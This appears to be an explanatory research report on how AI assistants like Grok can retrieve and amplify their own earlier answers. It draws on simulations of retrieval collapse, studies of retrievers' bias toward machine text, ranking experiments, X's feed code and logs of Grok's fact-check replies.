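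*RAG Collapse* concludes that "even a single self-authored reference can trigger collapse." One reference was enough for about one in five entity questions. The other questions that collapsed did so only as more articles came in.

How models use their sources helps explain why a small amount of text can have such a large effect. Druck and Smith found that answers generally name an entity more often than the sources do. If three source pages out of ten name a streamer, for example, more than three answers out of ten generally will too. The effect levels off at around five sources in ten, so a name that appears in half of the sources is about as likely to appear in an answer as one that appears in all of them. This is close to how the imagined assistant behaved when it always repeated the majority view about the bridge. A modest lead among the sources becomes near-unanimity among the answers,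 and in a loop those answers become the next round's sources.

### Why models cite their own text

Druck and Smith think the main cause is that models favour their own writing. To test this, they looked at the round in which one self-authored article competed with the remaining original pages. The answers cited self-authored articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that the detection program GPTZero classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for those it classed as human.

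GPTZero classified almost 40% of the original pages as AI-generated, yet only 3% of the entity questions had collapsed while the model was reading those pages. The result therefore comes from something about text made from the model's own answer, since AI authorship in general can't explain it.

Self-authored articles might be cited more often simply because they are better. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored articles did better on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question. The two groups tied on accuracy. When Druck and Smith compared only sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rates were 38.2% for self-authored articles and 13.3% for originals. They also used a regression to hold all eight scores constant, and estimated the advantage of self-authorship at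 about 26 percentage points. Being written by a different AI gave an article no advantage.

These controls make it unlikely that the self-authored articles won only because they were more relevant or better organised. They can't establish that the model prefers its own text as such, because each article, unlike the originals, was based on an answer that condensed the same pages the model was still reading. Such a summary will support almost every sentence of the next answer, whoever wrote it. GPT-5.2 scored each source separately, so its scores would not reflect this overlap. The scale also stops at 5, so two pages with full marks for directness can still differ in how closely they fit the question.

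Earlier research makes a real preference plausible. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models asked to rate texts recognise and favour their own. However, rating a text is a different task from choosing a source to cite. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model favours the articles for their style or for their content, which matches the answer it would give anyway. They suggest giving the model an article it wrote that argues for a different answer, or an article by another model. An article that gives the same answer in a person's own words would be equally useful.

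If models respond to their own style, the main danger for an assistant such as Grok is posts under @grok's name, and a user who rewords an answer weakens the effect. If models instead respond to a convenient summary of what they have already read, the reworded answer could be just as influential as the original.

### Why search software favours machine-written text

Before a model can cite a text, retrieval software has to find it. In the Search experiments, self-authored passages made up a larger share of what the software retrieved than of the pool. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that does not involve a model recognising itself.

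Huang and colleagues tested 13 neural retrievers, which turn a question and each passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers best match the question's. They used 14 collections in which each human-written passage has a machine-written version with the same meaning, so a retriever that ranked passages only by meaning should rank the two versions equally. They scored the top five results from −1 (all machine-written) to +1 (all human-written).

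The retrievers' preferences depended on how they were trained. Five had learned from large sets of questions with passages that people had marked as relevant, and all five favoured machine text on all 14 collections, though some of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The other eight, trained mostly in other ways, gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues then trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, a widely used set of marked passages. After this training, Contriever's score on the MS MARCO collection fell from +0.28 to +0.01. By a count of the published scores, the training pushed retrievers towards machine text in 34 of 42 comparisons. In the remaining eight comparisons, it reduced an existing preference for machine text.

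The preference probably comes from a shortcut in the training data. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more fluent (easier for a language model to predict) and to use slightly more specific words. Machine-written text has both properties, so a retriever that learns to score passages higher for them will also favor machine text. Huang and colleagues found that both properties do go with higher retrieval scores, but the correlations are only about 0.03 in size at most, so fluency and specific wording are at best two signs of a broader pattern. The preference persisted after they made the machine-written passages longer, so length doesn't explain it.

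Text that a model wrote may thus have an advantage both when software retrieves it and when the model decides what to use. It is unclear how far the first advantage applies on X, because xAI doesn't disclose how it trained the retriever for its semantic search of posts, and its keyword search works on a different principle.

### An earlier simulation and its puzzle

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a retrieval loop this way before *RAG Collapse* did. It simulated ten rounds with weaker models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2. The title comes from a 1970s theory of public opinion, in which people who think they are in the minority fall silent and so make the majority look larger than it is.

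The simulation used 200 questions from each of four standard question-answering tests. These questions had known answers, unlike most of Druck and Smith's. Five language models each wrote a passage of about 100 words on every question from memory, and these passages were added to a collection of human-written text. In later rounds, each model read the top five search results before writing, and its new passage was also added to the collection.

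The machine text improved retrieval at first. With BM25, the word-matching method, the share of questions on the TriviaQA test with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. By the tenth round, this measure of retrieval accuracy had fallen by an average of 21.4% on one test and 19.4% on another, relative to the first round with machine text. Yet the models' own answers were correct about as often as before.

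Average accuracy held steady because the right answers and the mistakes had both become fixed. Hardly any questions changed from right to wrong or back between the later rounds. When the models answered a question correctly, nearly all of its top results came to contain the correct answer, but this could not raise the score any further because one correct result was already enough. For questions they answered wrongly, correct passages dropped out of the top five.

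Chen and colleagues also report that human text shrank to less than 10% of the top 50 results. This figure is less dramatic than it looks, because by the tenth round the collection held 50 machine-written passages on each question, enough to fill every place. The first round is better evidence, because only five machine-written passages per question were then competing with the entire human collection. With one neural retriever, they filled more than 80% of the top five places on all four tests. With BM25, they filled between 20% and 58%. Some of this advantage reflected real relevance, since the models had written each passage to answer that question.

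Human text became rarer in the top five results even in a variant that brought in larger models as the rounds went on. Its share fell from 78% to 6% on one test and from 87% to 19% on another. Over the same rounds, the share of correct answers rose from 29.5% to 33.7% on the first test and from 35.5% to 44.2% on the second.

### Several models with one store

In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang and colleagues also tested their shared store of text with several ready-made language models, which read it through retrieval. They represented the models' responses as points in space, with similar texts close together, and tracked the distances between models. The models moved closer together over time, as in the simplified version that the researchers had analysed mathematically.

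Here the models converge on each other, whereas in the Twitch example a single model's own answers became less varied. This convergence makes a second opinion less useful. For example, asking Perplexity's bot to check Grok's answer about the bridge helps less if both have read the same thread. The simulation doesn't show how a group of models would respond to a specific false claim, and Druck and Smith have not yet tested whether one model is drawn to another's articles as strongly as to its own.

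### Losing variety and losing accuracy

The simulations give much better evidence for a loss of variety than for a loss of accuracy. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because answers to a question with one correct answer should agree. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) similarly notes that people who ask when a shop closes want the same correct answer every time. Druck and Smith did not measure whether answers became less accurate, and "best streamer" has no agreed correct answer to measure against.

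In Yu and colleagues' study of search results, accuracy also held steady while variety fell, but the steady accuracy was partly a result of the study's design. The researchers made their polished synthetic pages by having a model combine pages that Google had found. The synthetic pages were correct 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the original pages, so the pool became more accurate as it filled with AI text. Even so, the share of correct answers barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% when BM25 ranked the pages and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model did. Because the synthetic pages were made from other people's text and not from the system's own answers, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model retrieves its own mistakes.

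Variety still matters for accuracy, because when sources disagree, one of them may contradict a wrong answer. In the 2024 simulation, mistakes became permanent once that was no longer possible. A later answer can still correct Grok's mistake about the bridge while a search returns an accurate post, but this is unlikely once every result repeats the mistake. Accuracy averaged over all questions might look just as good as before.

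### How much AI text assistants already cite

A retrieval loop requires machine-written text among an assistant's sources, and such text is common. When Druck and Smith ran GPTZero on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions, it classified 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. (The first figure matches the citation rate for self-authored articles by coincidence.) The June share was higher for entity questions (45.8%) than for editorial ones (27.5%). Companies have a motive to publish pages about which product is best.

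An earlier count by Graphite, the company where Druck and Smith work, was much lower. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated. The two counts don't form a trend, because the 2025 count covered a different set of assistants and used another detector, Surfer, which wrongly flagged about 4% of human-written articles. The 2026 count also includes pages of mixed authorship as AI-generated. The rise from January to June is firmer evidence, since the questions and the detector stayed the same.

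Neither count separates out self-authored pages, the kind of text that caused collapse in the simulations. A detector cannot tell whether GPT-5.2 wrote a page from its own answer or another model wrote it from a company brochure.

A study of 27 systems led by the University of Copenhagen found that chatbots now draw on a wider range of claims than they did three years ago, as ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports. Even the most varied chatbot still trailed a simple web search by nearly 19%, and the researchers warn of "knowledge collapse" as people come to rely on chatbots, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The wider range counts against the idea that collapse is already widespread and severe. Self-retrieval could still be narrowing answers, because large improvements in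 models and their search tools over those three years could hide the effect.

### From web articles to posts on X

The simulated pools receive no fresh human text. Druck and Smith left it out because including it would have required too many arbitrary choices about its amount and content. In Hardt's terms, the original pages are the simulation's only stable signal, and two of the designs then discard them. On X, people post about a real bridge throughout the day. Their reports could stop a collapse in the pool, slow it, or have no effect if they aren't retrieved. None of these experiments can show which would happen.

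The experiments also fix in advance how often an answer returns. In every round, somebody publishes an article based on the latest answer to the question that the model will face next. Druck and Smith measured one factor in loop gain, how strongly each copy affects later answers, but assumed the other, how many copies each answer leads to. Their collapse rates therefore apply only if self-authored text keeps arriving, and they can't be used to calculate a real assistant's loop gain. A steady supply is more plausible on X than on the wider web because a public assistant publishes its own answers there automatically. But most of Grok's replies concern a particular thread, and a reply such as "Yes, two local outlets confirm it" may never come up in a search for the bridge's name.

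The length and form of Grok's replies, however, may make collapse more likely. Druck and Smith turned answers into full articles to make them look like the original pages. In earlier trials, they had fed back the raw answers, and collapse happened sooner and more often. It also happened quickly when an older model, GPT-5.1, wrote very short answers. Grok's replies are short and enter the search index unchanged. This is only a hint, because nobody has run the experiment with social posts, where the competing sources are also short.

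Other details of the set-up mean that the result could be stronger or weaker on a platform. The models saw page titles but no web addresses, so they could not easily give an established newspaper more weight than an unknown site. The instructions told them to answer from the supplied text and cite it, and Druck and Smith did not test instructions meant to preserve variety. The models also could not write their own search queries, whereas Grok can. A model that searches again after finding six near-identical posts might find different information, or it might find more posts like the first six.

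Graphite also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it advises companies on how to become more visible in AI search and gains from attention to how AI systems choose their sources. Axios noted its advisory work when it reported the findings in June 2026, two months before the academic version came out. Druck and Smith made some choices that worked against a dramatic result, such as turning raw answers into articles and using smaller passages in the Search design, and they have put their raw data online. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse*, written for the company's business readers, presents the same experiments and so adds no independent support.

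No other team appears to have published a replication or rebuttal by early December 2026. OpenAI told Axios that it was "constantly refining" its search and its models' behaviour, and Anthropic told Axios that it was always improving its methods. Neither company disputed the findings or said whether its products exclude self-authored pages from their sources. Replication would not be especially difficult. A run often cost $5 or more per question, so repeating the 101 entity questions in the Search design would cost perhaps several hundred dollars. Another team could also add a stream of human posts to the pool and measure how many are needed to keep the answers different from one another.

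## What studies of ranking systems show

The simulations of self-retrieval fixed in advance how often an answer returned to the assistant. On a real platform, that depends largely on ranking, which affects both which posts Grok reads and how many people see its replies and can repeat them. Researchers have run randomised experiments on such loops with real people for about 20 years, but the participants were choosing songs, comments and web pages rather than reading an assistant's answers.

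### How a ranking learns from its own choices

A feed shows people some posts, records what they click, updates its estimate of what they like and uses the estimate to choose the next posts. But people can click only on what they see, and they mostly click near the top.

Suppose two posts about the bridge are equally good, but whichever is on top gets 40 clicks per 100 visits and the other gets 20. If one post starts on top by chance, it will have 400 clicks after 1,000 visits, and the other will have 200. Software that ranks by clicks will treat the first post as twice as good and keep it on top. It could avoid this mistake by dividing each post's clicks by the usual number for its position, or by swapping the two posts now and then. The strength of the loop depends on how the software uses clicks as well as on how people behave.

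### Experiments with songs, votes and search results

A platform has only one history, so nobody can check whether a hit would have become a hit a second time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem by creating several histories at once. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

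The researchers randomly assigned some participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, the eight worlds listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

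In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

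The second experiment combined ranking with download counts, so it can't show the effect of ranking alone. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it. Their participants could take part only once and couldn't share opinions.

A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false positions, but the inversion did not last for the market as a whole, partly because the very best songs recovered. Quality seems to have acted like Hardt's stable signal, but for most songs it was too weak to undo the effect of the false ranking.

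Even one vote can have a lasting effect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave new comments on a news site a fake up-vote, a fake down-vote or no fake vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. A fake up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct a fake down-vote.

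Chance decided which comments got the extra vote, so quality can't explain the difference. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning the final score depends on the order of early events. If people treat claims the same way, undeserved early approval of a false post would be harder to undo than undeserved early criticism of a true one. But the experiment measured votes, and a reader can vote for a comment without believing it.

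*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) estimated the performative power of search engines by measuring the effect of position separately from any visible count. The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results before the page appeared, choosing an arrangement at random for each search. The change took about 40 milliseconds, and reloading the page didn't alter the arrangement. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analysed 45,625. They discarded each person's first four days in case awareness of the study had affected behaviour.

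| Change to the results page | Share of clicks before | Share of clicks after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first result down one place | 43% | 24% | 44% |
| Google, first result down two places | 43% | 16% | 63% |
| Google, second result down one place | about 15% | about 9% | 39% |
| Bing, first result down one place | about 49% | about 23% | 53% |

The Bing figures are much less certain, because only 1.1% of the clicks came from Bing. On Google pages with a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks through the combined effect of advertisements, the box and a drop of one place.

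In every arrangement, the result in the top place received the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked purely by clicks, its own data would therefore confirm each of these orders, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. Relevance still made a difference, since Google's usual first result got more clicks in the top place than the usual second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

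The volunteers may not be typical searchers, because the researchers recruited them personally. The experiment also measured only one step of the cycle, how position affects people's clicks. It didn't test what a search engine would learn from those clicks over many rounds.

### When a loop narrows what people see

Researchers can run simulations for as many rounds as they want, but they have to assume how people behave. An influential early example is *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), by Allison Chaney and colleagues. "Algorithmic confounding" is their name for what happens when a recommender learns from behaviour that its earlier recommendations influenced.

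*T-RECS* (2021), which presents a toolkit for such simulations, explains the design. Each item has a true value for each simulated user, who knows that value only imperfectly. In each round, the user picks one item from a list, and an item's position affects its chance of being picked. The recommender either learns once and stays fixed, or keeps learning from choices that its own lists have shaped. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the loop.

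Chaney and colleagues found that the loop made users behave more alike than they would have if each had received the recommendations that suited them best, with no corresponding benefit to users. The loop also amplified the recommender's effect on which items people consumed. This can happen when many users choose an item because it is near the top of the list, and the software infers that they share a taste and recommends the same further items to all of them. This mechanism requires users to rely on the list to some extent and the software to treat choices influenced by the list as evidence of their preferences.

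A feed can also narrow for one person without making different people more alike. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Ray Jiang and colleagues, separates two causes of this narrowing. It uses "filter bubble" for the limited selection the software shows and "echo chamber" for a change in the user's interests through repeated exposure. It also derives sufficient conditions for the system to degenerate over time.

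The same posts can change a person's interests slightly or without limit, depending on how the person responds to repeated exposure. In an invented example, a person's interest in bridge disasters starts at 0.1, on a scale where zero is indifference, and each post on the subject increases it by 10 percent. After 10 posts it is 0.26, and after 50 it is 11.7. Someone who starts at −0.1 moves just as far in the other direction. But if the first post adds 0.01 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total increase never exceeds 0.02.

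*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) reports that Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration and a large pool of candidate items slow degeneration. Random exploration means sometimes showing items that the software doesn't predict the user will like, which produces evidence that the usual choices would never provide.

More recent experiments with real viewers suggest that exposure changes people less than it does in some such models. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a video site resembling YouTube and varied the political slant of its recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the recommendations substantially changed what people watched but had little effect on their policy opinions. The exposure was brief,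 so slower effects remain possible. For a retrieval loop, the change in viewing may matter more than the small effect on opinions, since people can repost a claim without having a firm view on it.

### Grok's part in X's feed

X first published the code for its feed in 2023 but did not keep it up to date, according to Social Media Today. The same outlet reports Elon Musk's statement that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the new code within a week, and xAI released it on 20 January, PPC Land reports. Six days later, the European Commission extended an existing inquiry into X's recommendations, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The inquiry now covers X's "recently announced switch to a Grok-based recommender system", according to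 the Commission, as quoted by IT-Online.

The published code is for X's main recommended feed, "For You". xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes the May version, which first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and likely matches from the rest of X. A model called Phoenix then predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, including liking, replying to and reporting it. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Harmful or unwelcome actions have negative weights.

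"Grok-based" refers to the design of Phoenix. According to xAI's *Phoenix* (2026), xAI adapted the core architecture for recommendation from Grok-1, a model it had released openly. Phoenix works from a user's past behaviour and from numerical codes for posts and authors, and does not read posts as the chatbot does. Bessi (2026) writes in *xAI* that it has "no idea what a post is 'about'". The example model takes up to 128 past interactions, according to a walkthrough by nisalrenuja (2026), *X For You Feed Algorithm*. The shared design therefore gives no reason to think that the chatbot's opinions directly determine the order of the feed.

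*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading made with AI tools, lists the weights in that release as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actions. A 10% chance of a like or a 1% chance of a reply therefore adds 0.05 to a post's score. A one-in-5,000 chance of a report subtracts about 0.047, nearly cancelling either gain.

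The weights change often. Mick, another commentator who reads the code with AI help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like had a weight of 0.708 in a release after 24 November.

The weight on replies contributed to a feedback loop on X. In an article on a study of the feed, 404 Media (2026) reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, had told users that angry replies led the feed to show people more of the content that provoked them. The month before, X had raised the reply weight for posts by friends, which Bier said cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. He had introduced the change on 13 July as "a small tweak", as quoted in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

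Bier called the change a 15-fold boost, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making it four times as large. The boost applies to original posts when the user and author follow each other. Bier's statement is good evidence that X's staff saw a loop operating, but weaker evidence of how much the change reduced it. A fall that large would mean that the loop's strength depended heavily on a number X can change at will.

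X's code also contains versions of the remedies that Jiang and colleagues studied. In the August release, the software could move one little-seen post by a small account up to around 15th or 16th place. It also reduced the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second, 43.75% for the third and eventually 25%. Another step favoured posts that differed from one another. The code does not show how much variety these steps preserve.

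### How X treats Grok's own replies

Neither xAI's description of the feed nor any of these outside readings mentions a special rule for replies by @grok, but the general rules for replies give some clues. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the August code multiplied a reply's score by 0.75 even when the user followed its author. By the release Mick examined, the only posts For You took from accounts the user didn't follow were original ones.

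If these rules apply to @grok, the feed should seldom show its replies to strangers. A new post containing a screenshot of a reply would count as an original post and could reach more people. Ranking would then favour retellings of Grok's replies over the replies themselves, and retellings are harder to exclude from Grok's searches than posts from its own account.

Alongside Phoenix, a service called Grox uses the Grok language model to detect spam, sort posts by topic and judge their quality. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found that Grox also scores replies from 0 to 3 after reading the surrounding conversation. Bessi reports that X stores these scores, but Aras could not establish where the product uses them. Mick describes an "llm slop" label that X's spam checks can put on a reply for 30 days.

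One version of Grok may therefore be grading another's replies. If the grader favoured its own kind of writing, as the models in *RAG Collapse* may have done, @grok's answers could rank higher than they deserved. A check for machine-written "slop" could instead push them lower. X may also exempt the account from both the grading and the check. A researcher with access to the scores could find out which of these happens by comparing the scores of Grok's replies with those of human replies of similar content.

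Other parts of the system are missing from the public code. In the May release, Aras counted 18 references to a shared module that X had not published. The release also left out the instructions that Grox gives to the language model. xAI supplied a miniature two-layer version of Phoenix instead of the full trained model. Mick could not confirm whether one of the newest rules was active because its switch was not public.

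Publishing a learned model's code also reveals less than publishing fixed rules. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, points out in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code showed a preference for Musk's posts. A preference that Phoenix had learned from data would be hidden in its weights. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

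The order of X's search results is the ranking that matters most for retrieval, and even a complete and verified For You feed would leave it out. A post can rank high in the feed and low in search, or the reverse.

### From clicks to claims

The experiments apply most directly to the people who see an assistant's posts. They give good reason to expect that a prominent Grok reply will attract more attention than an equally good one lower down, and that visible approval will bring more approval. The click figures don't apply to Grok's reading, because a person often stops at the first search result, whereas a model receives all the retrieved posts at once. Moving a post from first to second place may hardly affect the answer, but if the search returns 20 posts, moving one from 20th to 21st means the model doesn't receive it.

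In Music Lab, the same song did well in one world and poorly in another. Similarly, the same false claim could spread widely after one Grok reply and disappear after another, so a case study of a single incident, whether famous or harmless, can't establish the average loop gain. Researchers would need to study many comparable claims or run an experiment that randomly changed which replies people saw.

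The largest difference is that an assistant's reply makes a claim and a click does not. Someone who clicks on a report of a collapsed bridge may be trying to find out whether it is true. The click can move the report up the page, but it adds no new evidence and leaves an accurate post further down unchanged. Similarly, downloads in Music Lab made some songs more popular but did not create new ones. When Grok replies that the bridge has collapsed, it adds another statement that later searches can find.

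An assistant can also weaken the loop by writing new text, whereas software that only ranks posts can move a false report up or down. Grok can detect that five matching reports all quote the same anonymous account, and answer that nobody has confirmed the collapse. That answer may then turn up in later searches and counter the original claim.

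## What logs of public assistants show

Records of Grok's posts on X provide real counts for parts of the loop that researchers had to assume in the simulations. Three of the four largest collections come from Bobek and colleagues, Mei and colleagues, and *@GrokSet*. The fourth comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which gathered fact-check requests addressed to Grok or Perplexity's bot.

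| Study | Period in 2025 | Contents | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May | 169,137 requests with replies, all languages | Random sample drawn minute by minute |
| *@GrokSet* | March to early October | 182,707 threads with 1,098,394 posts, all languages | Threads traced back from Grok's replies |
| Mei and colleagues | 15 August to 17 November | 41,735 exchanges in English | 500 a day, spread over the hours in line with use |
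| Renault and colleagues | February to September | 1,671,841 fact-check requests in English | All the requests they could identify |

Each collection is incomplete. *@GrokSet* starts from Grok's replies, so it misses requests that Grok ignored and may overrepresent busy or controversial threads. Two of the studies cover only English, although about half of all requests are in other languages. Bobek et al. and Mei et al. used language models to sort requests by purpose. The models matched human judgement only fairly well, so the percentages for each purpose are approximate.

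### How often Grok posts, and about what

Grok posted an average of 13,088 replies an hour, or about 2.2 million a week, during the three months that Mei and colleagues covered. The last week of August was unusual, with over four million replies. Use jumped around the time the Grok account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views.

In the spring sample, 36.6% of requests were for general information and 17.8% were for verification. In the autumn sample, 51% were for information and 21.7% were for a fact check, but a request in that sample could fall into several categories. Renault and colleagues put fact-checking at only 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The periods overlap, so the gap probably reflects different definitions more than a change in use. Even a narrow count is large. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported from an earlier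 version of the Renault paper that 447,083 posts between March and September tagged Grok to check another post. "@grok is this true?" was the most common message of all.

Politics came up in 38% of the spring exchanges and 37% of the autumn conversations. The largest topics in *@GrokSet* include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. People dispute the facts on such subjects and have a motive to repeat an answer that favours their side. Mei and colleagues found that a user wanted Grok's support in an argument in 19.4% of exchanges. Some users quoted an earlier Grok post to make their point instead of asking again, so Grok's words appeared again under the user's name. The researchers did not count how often this happened.

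Other users asked Grok to summarise what people on X were saying about a current event. Answering this requires a search of X, and the results may include Grok's own replies.

### When a reply arrives, and who sees it

The median request to Grok came 5.2 hours after the thread began in the spring sample and 7.8 hours after in the autumn sample. Grok then took a median of 2.7 minutes to answer. If someone posted the report of the collapsed bridge at noon, a typical request would come between about 5 and 8 p.m.

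Human correction takes longer. In Community Notes, X's volunteer fact-checking system, contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note once contributors who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. Bobek and colleagues found that, when a post got such a note, the note took a median of 21 hours to appear, and in 85.7% of those cases somebody had already called on Grok. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received any note, and contributors rated fewer than one note in five helpful. So when a second reader tags Grok in the same thread, the thread will often contain Grok's first answer and no note contradicting it.

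Few people see a typical Grok reply. The median was 44 views in spring and 20 views after 48 hours in autumn, compared with 39,304 for the posts that opened the autumn conversations. Three quarters of the autumn replies got no likes, and 95.2% got no reposts. But Grok posts so many replies that the totals are large. If the English sample is typical, people repost about 15,000 of Grok's replies each day, and all its replies together get about 46 million daily views.

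A small audience makes it less likely that people will retell an answer, but it doesn't weaken the loop inside a thread.

### Fewer replies, but as many quotations

*@GrokSet* compares Grok's posts with people's posts in the same threads, excluding each thread's opening post. Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes and 2.55 replies, while people's averaged 54.5 likes and 4.48 replies. A few very popular threads could distort these averages, so the researchers also fitted a statistical model that compares posts within each thread. With it, they estimated that Grok's posts get 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies.

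These percentages are easy to misread because the model adds one to each count before taking the logarithm. A drop from 0.6 replies to none therefore counts as a 37.5% fall, from 1.6 to 1. The gap is real, but it may be less than one reply per post where most posts get few replies.

Quote posts, in which a user shares a post with a comment, show no such gap. Grok's posts averaged 0.68 quotes and people's 0.55, but these are best treated as about equal because the margins of error overlap slightly and the researchers give no within-thread estimate for quotes. Grok's posts did draw many more quotes relative to replies, about 27 for every 100 replies, compared with 12 for people's posts.

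This difference affects how a mistake spreads. A reply stays in the thread, where it may correct Grok's answer for the next reader, while a quote post carries the answer to the quoting user's followers and adds another post that a search can find. Grok's answers seem to leave their threads about as often as people's posts do, but attract fewer responses within them. Some of those quotes will mock or correct Grok, and *@GrokSet* does not separate them from approving ones.

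The averages in *@GrokSet* are also far from typical. Grok's posts there average 50 times as many likes as those Mei and colleagues collected, which averaged 0.78. Both studies cover Grok in overlapping months, so the difference probably comes mostly from their sampling methods. *@GrokSet* is more useful for studying prominent threads than ordinary ones, which the other study represents better.

The counts roughly indicate one factor in loop gain, the number of copies each answer leads to. If every quote post counts as a copy, an answer in *@GrokSet* leads to about 1.7 copies, including the answer itself, so the gain would exceed one only if each copy led to more than about 0.6 further answers repeating the claim. An ordinary reply that nobody quotes is the only copy, so it would have to lead to more than one further answer. Screenshots, paraphrases and news stories would lower both thresholds,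 but the figures don't include them.

### How accurate the fact checks are

Renault and colleagues compared the bots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The humans agreed with one another only 64% of the time, so no bot could have agreed with all of them. Grok's agreement rate was about 85% of the humans' rate.

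Versions of Grok that the researchers used through xAI's API agreed with the checkers more often than the bot on X did, and the difference from the human level was no longer statistically significant. Something about the bot on X therefore seems to lower its agreement. The cause could be the posts it reads in the thread, but the bot may also use a different model, search less or follow different instructions.

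When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. In the *LLM Web Dynamics* simulation, models that read a shared store of text grew more alike. This much disagreement would be surprising if shared threads had a strong effect of this kind on X. A weaker effect remains possible, because nobody has measured how often the bots would agree without the thread.

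Breaking news is especially difficult for AI assistants. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting neutrally worded questions to Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT just before it published its own checks. The models made many mistakes. Some misidentified footage from elsewhere as being from Iran or Israel, and at least one treated AI-generated political banners as real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) had described similar problems when much fake and recycled war footage was circulating. An early mistake is also most likely to return as evidence in a later search while news is breaking, because there are few independent reports to outweigh it.

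### Whether people change their minds or their behaviour

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading a fact check by one of these bots changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks did in earlier studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew the check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

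An older experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that fact checks from language models can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The two results are compatible, since someone who trusts a fact check will also follow it when it is wrong. However, both experiments showed people the fact checks, whereas most of Grok's replies on X have few readers.

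Users may also call on Grok to avoid being attacked. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, examined 100 corrections of false claims. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who corrected a claim in their own words received a personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok. If users notice this, machine-written corrections could replace some human ones. But the study is small, and it counted only attacks on the person making the correction, while Mei and colleagues saw many users insult Grok itself.

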